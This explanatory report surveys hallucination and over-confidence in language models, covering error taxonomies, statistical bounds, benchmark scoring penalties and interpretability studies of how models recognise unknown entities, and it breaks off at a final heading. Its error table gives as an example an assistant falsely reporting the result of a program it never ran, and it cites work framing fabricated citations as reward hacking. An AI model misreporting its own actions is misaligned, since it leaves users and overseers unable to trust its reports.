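# Hallucination and over-confidence in language models: kinds of error, probable causes, and whether errors return after a fix

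## What hallucination and over-confidence are, and the main kinds of error

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs built around a large language model, a statistical model that continues text. They answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false. Researchers usually call these falsehoods hallucinations. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models recall facts better than they did a year before, but that even the leading ones still give confident wrong answers at significant rates.

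In 2025 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT "Who is the Pope?" and it answered "Francis", although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. RNZ (2025) reported that Dutch media got the same answer from Copilot and Gemini. The answer was false. It was also over-confident, because it included no warning that the model's training text stops at some date and that the pope may have changed since.

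A model can be wrong without being over-confident, and vice versa. The answer "Francis, as far as my training text goes, but that may be out of date" would have been just as wrong but would have misled far fewer people. A lucky guess stated with certainty is correct but over-confident. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, without signalling doubt. *Over-confidence* means expressing more certainty than the model's accuracy on such questions justifies. A reader can often identify a hallucination by checking one answer against a reference book, but detecting over-confidence takes many answers, because accuracy is a rate. The toolkit on news assistants from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, also separates the two, listing "Hallucinated sources or links" under sourcing faults and "Over-confident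 tone" under operational ones.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know".

### Where an answer comes from

To make a *base model*, developers start with an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. Many documents continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so the model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability. If the sentence is about a private person's birthday, the training text may not contain the answer. The model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and gives most of it to those that look like dates. This procedure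 does not label sentences as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors follow from ordinary statistics, because where a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, some of what it generates will be false.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues, human preferences between answers, and automatic rewards. Developers can use it to teach the model to abstain when it is unsure, but they can also end up teaching it to guess. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and *reward models* (models that developers train to predict what raters will like) learn the same preference, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the way researchers grade tests. If a test gives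 one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would score higher. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, rather than add new hallucination tests.

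The behaviour of deployed assistants fits this account. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, sent models more than 22,000 prompts about public services. Computer Weekly reports that the models tried to answer every query and rarely indicated that they did not know. But these results don't show how much of this behaviour comes from missing knowledge and how much from a trained habit of answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes in their theory but do not separate them empirically.

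At each position, the model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. A program draws one token from that list, appends it to the text and repeats, a process called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always takes the most likely token, and at higher values less likely tokens are drawn more often. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a user who asks ten times should expect to see both. A different token early on can also change the rest of the answer.

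Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims as true or false, sending each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, according to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026). Someone who asked about one of these claims only once would not see that the answers varied. Overall accuracy was about 80%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, this is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%.

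### Researchers do not agree on what the word covers

Early researchers mostly studied tasks with a source text, such as summarising, so their main distinction is between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something that can't be verified from it. If an article reports that a minister resigned on Tuesday, a summary that says "Monday" contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds "after a quarrel with her deputy" contains an extrinsic one. The quarrel may have happened, and the title of a 2022 paper, *Hallucinated but Factual!*, refers to such cases.

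Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, that scheme no longer covered every case, and a second distinction became common between *factuality* (whether the output agrees with the world) and *faithfulness* (whether it agrees with the instruction, the supplied text and itself). *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides these two branches into 11 types. The factuality branch includes misremembered facts, invented entities and invented claims about real entities. In the paper's example, an answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. The faithfulness branch includes leaving out details when the task requires all of them, and even doing a different task from the one in the instruction.

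The distinction matters for detection because an unfaithful summary can be checked against its source, while catching a factual error requires outside knowledge. Xu and colleagues' larger detection model classified 83% of test items correctly, though the team had deliberately inserted most of the errors. For misremembered facts, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 35.9 out of 100. It often classified text containing such errors as error-free, which the team attributes mainly to the model's limited background knowledge.

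*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led audit from October 2026, examines how far definitions of hallucination have diverged. The audit finds disagreement over whether the output has to be wrong about a source, the world, an instruction or its own logic. Definitions also differ on how convincing the output has to be, from merely fluent to unjustifiably certain. People disagree about the name too. In an earlier survey cited in the audit, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", and others argue for "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that patients produce to fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive.

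Kim and colleagues audited the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Thirty-six (40%) define hallucination as any factual error, however hesitant the wording. Thirty-two (35%) include only confident or plausible errors, 19 (21%) use the term for unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and four (4%) use it for output that contradicts itself. The team also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper, before telling them the team's hypotheses. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

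The survey covered only 24 people, and Kim and colleagues argue for the strict definition themselves, so a sceptic may discount it somewhat. The paper-by-paper listing is harder to discount. Even among the 32 papers that define hallucination as a confident error, only 15 acknowledge that it differs from uncertainty, according to the listing. Seven use signs of uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, and ten treat all incorrect outputs alike.

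Published hallucination rates depend on which responses are counted. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, says "I don't know" to 15 and confidently gives a wrong answer to 25, its hallucination rate is 25% when only confident errors count and 40% when every response other than the right one does. Both rates are correct under their own definitions, but a table that included both would not give a valid comparison.

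The strict reading seems good to me mainly because a wrong answer without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean only that a response does not express uncertainty, so a confident response need not be emphatic. The obvious weakness is that a developer could lower the hallucination rate by making a model hedge everything. That is a reason to publish the share of hedged and declined answers next to the hallucination rate, and Kim and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

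### Seven kinds of error

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The errors were of different kinds. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the findings, describes an answer from Gemini about small-boat arrivals in Britain in the first half of 2026. Gemini took a running total of 14,526 as of 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini and Claude also sometimes gave £8.86 as a weekly asylum support payment, more than a year after £9.95 had replaced it. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem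 is that the chatbots sound equally confident whether an answer is right or out of date.

The table sorts such errors by what goes wrong. Where no source appears, the example is an illustration.

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at a rarely recorded fact | An exact day and month for the birthday of someone whose birthday hardly any text mentions | An outside record, if there is one |
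| Invented source or policy | Llama 3.1 8B, in Computer Weekly's account, called a court order essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate | The real rulebook or library catalogue |
| Misreported document | Gemini apparently took a comedian's satirical column about Elon Musk at face value in an answer to Radio France, according to RNZ | The document |
| False report of the model's own actions | An assistant reports the result of a program that it never ran | A log of what the system did |
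| Slip in a small task | An assistant counts two e's in "bookkeeper", which has three | A recount |
| Outdated fact given as current | DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, as TRT Haber reports | A current source |
| Certainty that does not match accuracy | ChatGPT's ten verdicts on one claim split five to five, in HealthDay's account; or an assistant abandons a correct answer because the user objects | Many answers, or a second round of questions |

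These kinds of error can overlap. The answer "Francis", for example, is both outdated and stated with unwarranted certainty. But their causes probably differ more than their appearance suggests. A guessed birthday fills a gap in what the model learned. A miscounted letter is more likely to come from the way the model receives text, since a token usually contains several letters. An outdated fact was once correct, so more training on the same old text would only reinforce it.

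Classification also depends on who does it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. When one answer described the first testing of a microphone array, the model developer on the team classified the error as missing detail, while the expert also saw that the order of events was wrong. The team derived 20 error patterns, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms, from 68 questions and answers. Ten other scientists then tried the list, which seemed to help them notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had previously overlooked. Error counts from people without such a list, or without the expertise, are therefore likely to be too low.

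Error rates also depend on whether one counts answers or individual claims. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. The 45% includes much more than hallucination, so the 20% is a closer measure of it. That 20% is roughly a *response-level error rate*, the share of answers with at least one false claim. The *claim-level error rate*, the share of individual claims that are false, can be far lower. If each of ten claims in an answer has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of answers will contain an error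 (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Four senses in which an error comes back

"It made the same mistake again" can describe four different observations, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The simplest kind of return is on *resampling*, when somebody gives the same prompt to the same model in a new conversation. Because the model samples its answers, an error should be measured by how often it appears. If an error appears in a fifth of runs, a single rerun will look clean four times out of five with nothing repaired, and five reruns will all be clean about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Full Fact's daily questions come close to resampling. Several models dated England's last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and to 2022 on others. But the search results behind an answer and the model itself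 can also change over ten weeks, so sampling may not explain all of the variation.

An error can also return in *another wording*, when the user rephrases the question. Some errors disappear when an equivalent question is asked, while others persist in every version tried. Kim and colleagues classify hallucinations by this difference.

Other errors come from *earlier in the conversation or from a stored memory*. An assistant's input for each new reply normally includes the earlier turns of the chat, so a false statement in the third turn is still part of the input in the tenth. The false statement can also come from the user. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes an experiment in which researchers repeated false statements many times in one chat, and GPT-3.5, now an old model, came to accept some that it had first rejected. Opening a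 new chat normally removes the cause, unless the assistant keeps notes between conversations and one of them is false.

In the last sense, an error returns after a correction or a model update, which are separate events. A fact-checker's published correction doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so it can affect an answer only if the assistant looks it up or a developer later trains the model on it. In another trial, Full Fact saw some chatbots correct themselves within days, often citing its articles, while others repeated the error. A model update changes the internal numbers, which can correct wrong answers but can also make right ones wrong. Testers need to ask the same questions before and after an update to find out which has happened. The BBC/EBU researchers report improvement since an earlier BBC study of assistants, but add that the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

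## A stranger's birthday: guessing at rarely recorded facts

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. Over three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The team also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but invented the title and got the year wrong by one. DeepSeek's R1 model placed the dissertation at Harvard and Meta's Llama 4 Scout placed it at MIT, each with a different invented title.

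Three attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the three different dates suggest that the model had not learned any particular date and sampled plausible ones instead. A model that had learned one false date from a web page would probably have repeated it. A tester who later searched only for "15 June" might never see it again and conclude that the error had gone, even though every run produced a false birthday.

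Newer models make this kind of mistake too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work, that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the acronym PGGB in November 2025. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise an invented detail without looking anything up. He also tested language models as judges, and the best ones spotted known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

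### Why a poor judge of statements also generates errors

Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is at least as hard, because a model that generates well can also be used as a judge. Such a model has to give valid statements a high probability and errors a low one, so it can judge statements by accepting those whose probability exceeds a threshold. If a model is a poor judge by this method, it must also generate errors, and their theorem gives a minimum for how many.

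Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. For one person's birthday, in a fixed format and ignoring 29 February, E contains 364 wrong dates. V contains the right date and "I don't know", which counts as valid. The judge then takes a test. Half the items come from the *training distribution*, the wider body of text of which the training data are a sample, and the proof assumes that all of this text is valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. The judge accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The bound is

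err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an error. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each appears with probability 1/(2|E|). The judge accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model therefore generates any accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

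Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements. These are twice as probable in the training distribution as in the test, because only half the test items come from training text. To within the gap δ, the model must put as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Little of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

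For example, a person's birthday may appear somewhere in the wider body of text but not in the sample the model learned from.

| Quantity | Model that guesses evenly among 365 dates | Model that always answers "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rate, err_iiv | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valid statements divided by errors | 2/364 ≈ 0.005 | 2/364 ≈ 0.005 |
| Gap, δ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower bound on err | 0.995 | Below zero, so no constraint |
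| Actual err | 364/365 ≈ 0.997 | 0 |

Neither model gives the right date enough probability to pass the threshold, so both are equally bad at telling right dates from wrong ones. The abstaining model still makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a reply that has zero probability for this person in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes such improvements. A base model therefore tends to state dates about as often as people do, even when it never learned the dates. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, but a small δ is a much weaker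 property because it compares two totals at a single threshold.

### From one birthday to a fifth of them

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, dealt only with facts that follow no pattern, and left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. The 2025 paper adds both and derives the earlier result as a special case. That result uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. Turing's method then estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species.

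If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated base model will give dates for those people anyway, and 364 out of 365 such guesses will be wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but the calculation uses them to estimate how many others are missing.

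The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that 20%. With sr for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays with sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and a billion guarantee about 19%. The rule of thumb is thus a statement about very large training sets. They also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is no more than about sr, so in this setting the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

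### What the bound leaves open

The 20% result assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This is almost exactly true of birthdays, but not of nationalities, which a person's name often hints at. The result also assumes that questions come in the same proportions as in the training data, which may not be true of what people ask an assistant. It further assumes that all the training text is true, but this is less worrying because false text would probably add errors.

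"Valid" also has a technical meaning. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the Kalai–Vempala framework defines truth only by the documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

The invented dissertation titles are harder for the theory to explain than the birthday. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, library catalogues and other people's references, so few of them should be one-off facts. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* article that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is a different cause from missing data. For birthdays and similar facts, they report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the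 predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

This doesn't prove that a finished assistant has to hallucinate, because the bound only limits models with a small δ, and post-training can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use as an assistant. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. We still need to explain why it hasn't.

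### A guess costs nothing when only right answers count

Kalai and colleagues' answer is all-or-nothing grading, under which a guess can't lower the score. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

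Their alternative is to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

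| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* article has 3.)

Some school examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in the question. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess about the acronym and be cautious about the lift.

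SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the choice of score can hide. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on it:

| Model | "I don't know" or no specific answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. The newer model was more cautious but still answered too often. Only 22 of its 48 answers (46%) were right, so it would have scored higher, at zero, by never answering.

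For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and also tried telling the models to make their best guess if unsure. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of questions, and its right answers from 16.0% to 21.8%. That is about 56 more wrong answers and 6 more right ones per hundred questions. Abstaining had therefore lost the model few right answers, since only around one in ten of the answers it had withheld was right. Because a model that abstains still lacks the fact, one sentence from the user is enough to bring most of the wrong answers back.

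### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that already penalises wrong answers. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without search, and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

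Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one question, the model being tested must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which matches the rule above with t = 0.5. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025.

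The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is unusual because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. It divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of replies that are not fully correct.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the first version. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The gap between the two implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. It didn't give a fully correct answer to 32% of questions, and its hallucination rate, the share of those it answered wrongly, is roughly 70% (22/32). Only about a quarter of the answers it gave were false (22 out of 90, ignoring partially correct answers).

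Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model in the 2025 paper, got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it also answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. The two models took different versions of the test, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the same share of wrong answers gives a hallucination rate of 26% for a model that knows little and about 70% for one that knows a lot.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it can't have answered more than about 4% of all questions wrongly, far below Fable's 22%. Argon isn't in the top three that Artificial Analysis lists for either accuracy or net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, which, with a 4% hallucination rate, means its accuracy is at most about 48%. That is at least 20 percentage points lower than Fable's.

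Gemini 4 Carbon currently has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each one loses three points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

### Would new grading be enough?

The direct evidence from Kalai and colleagues is a February 2026 experiment on four models that were then near the frontier. They tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The remedy lowered ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the remedy improved all four models' scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer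 who used the stated penalty would have kept the remedy, but would probably have rejected it if they had chosen methods by accuracy.

This supports the claim about incentives but doesn't show that new grading would produce better models, because the team changed the instructions and scoring for finished models and didn't train any model with the penalty. Kalai and colleagues report that, with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, even though the prompt explained the scoring. The models would have done better by never answering. The team also concedes that ordinary tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be.

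A more basic objection is that models may be unable to identify which of their answers are wrong. In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which answers to withhold.

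Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 75 out of 100 questions right. To cut its wrong answers from 25 to 5, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, about 39 of the 75. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold around 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

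If this is right, a penalty mostly trades useful answers for fewer errors, and developers may not accept the loss. Yona and colleagues also argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, with little improvement in recognising what they don't know. Fable 5.1 seems to fit that description. The best model at AA-Omniscience's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% right and about 31% wrong, so Fable has nearly doubled the right answers but cut the wrong ones by less than a third. The two Gemini 4 models fit less well. Carbon got 59% right and an estimated 5% wrong, which looks better than the simulation would suggest, but we can't tell from the scores how many of its unanswered questions it would have got right.

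The two accounts can be reconciled. Weak discrimination can't explain a score below zero when the model has been told the penalty. A model whose confidence was 49% on every question, matching its average accuracy, would abstain from all of them at a threshold of 75% and score zero. The negative scores in the *Nature* experiment therefore suggest over-confidence or a failure to follow the stated rule, and training with penalties could plausibly reduce both. Correct answers lost through abstention are a separate problem, which better grading won't solve unless it also leads developers to improve the confidence signal.

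Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and say how sure it is. They call this *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that the wording of an answer should match how consistently the model would give it. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably repeat the answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so under this approach it should say that it is uncertain. A date with a clear warning is more useful than a bare date, but for a birthday "I don't know" seems better still, because a one-in-365 guess has almost no value.

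Part of the gain comes from the definition, because Yona and colleagues use the strict sense of "hallucination", which excludes hedged wrong answers. They also accept that their proposal doesn't help when a model would give the same wrong answer every time. They call those errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

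## A familiar name: how a model decides whether it knows the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin is an invented name. When asked the same thing in chat format, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The model's weights were the same both times, so the chat format must trigger some computation that turns a guess into a refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of that computation by comparing how the model handled Batkin's name and that of the basketball player Michael Jordan.

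A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that tends to be active when the text involves a particular concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. In an *intervention*, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running and see how its answer changes.

The Anthropic team trained a substitute model, with 30 million features, to imitate much of Claude's computation in a more readable form. For each answer, they graphed the features that influenced it most, then labelled and grouped those features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute, it only provides hypotheses about Claude, which the team tested by intervening in Claude itself.

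In their account, the model refuses by default because the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is. Batkin's name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that group. The word "sport" activates other features that push the model towards naming one, but they are too weak to override the refusal. When the question is about Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

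This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They seem to have responded to his familiar name, which is a poor guide to whether the model can name one of his papers.

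| Question | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raised the "known entity" and "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lowered the "known answer" features | It sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raised the "unknown name" features | It still did not refuse |
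| A paper by Batson | Raised the "known answer" features | It invented an answer, and a stronger push had a stronger effect |
| A paper by Karpathy | Lowered the "known" features substantially | It eventually refused |

This evidence is causal, because changing the features changed the answers. But the third result went against the team's expectations, and they generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get an interesting effect. Such a large push shows that a feature *can* produce a refusal or a guess, but it is weaker evidence that the feature normally determines which one occurs. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

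Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also chose their examples because the method worked on them. The Karpathy experiment therefore explains one false answer fairly well, but we can't tell from it how many hallucinations arise in the same way. The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation might be another case, since he is a published computer scientist, but that is a guess.

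### A recognition signal that predates the assistant

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in smaller, openly available models. They studied Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They prompted each model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

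They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal numbers down into features, to look for features that were active on one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, the "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". They checked the features on 283 songs released after the models' training text ends. The "unknown" features were active more often on these songs, and the "known" features less often.

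To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal numbers:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the list of numbers at one token, d is the feature's direction, and α sets the steering strength. They tested the chat version of the smaller Gemma on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it refused without steering. Raising the "unknown" feature brought refusals to nearly 100%, while raising the "known" feature reduced them slightly. Steering could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, which the Anthropic team did not manage with the "unknown name" features in Claude.

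These pushes were also large, about twice the usual size of the whole list of numbers. The team avoided that problem in another experiment by editing the model's parameters so that no layer could write anything in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Removing a signal that the model normally produces gives better evidence that the model uses it than adding an oversized signal does. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, but with weaker effects.

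The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which was not trained to refuse, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore probably connected refusal to a recognition signal that already existed. This fits the Batkin example, where the model guessed when continuing text but declined in a chat. A base model may contain information about which names are unfamiliar and still guess, because training it to predict text does little to discourage guessing.

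The features also seem to affect whether the model retrieves a fact. Certain attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, carry facts from the end of a name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if it was known.

The smaller Gemma's explicit reports of what it knew were less reliable than this internal signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted the answer only a little.

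The team also took questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and looked for a feature whose activity differed between the two groups before the answer began. The best one separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, near the lower end of the range that Yona and colleagues reported. It is also active on sentences about undisclosed or undecided things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The team did not change this feature to see whether errors would fall, so it may be correlated with errors without causing them.

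### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

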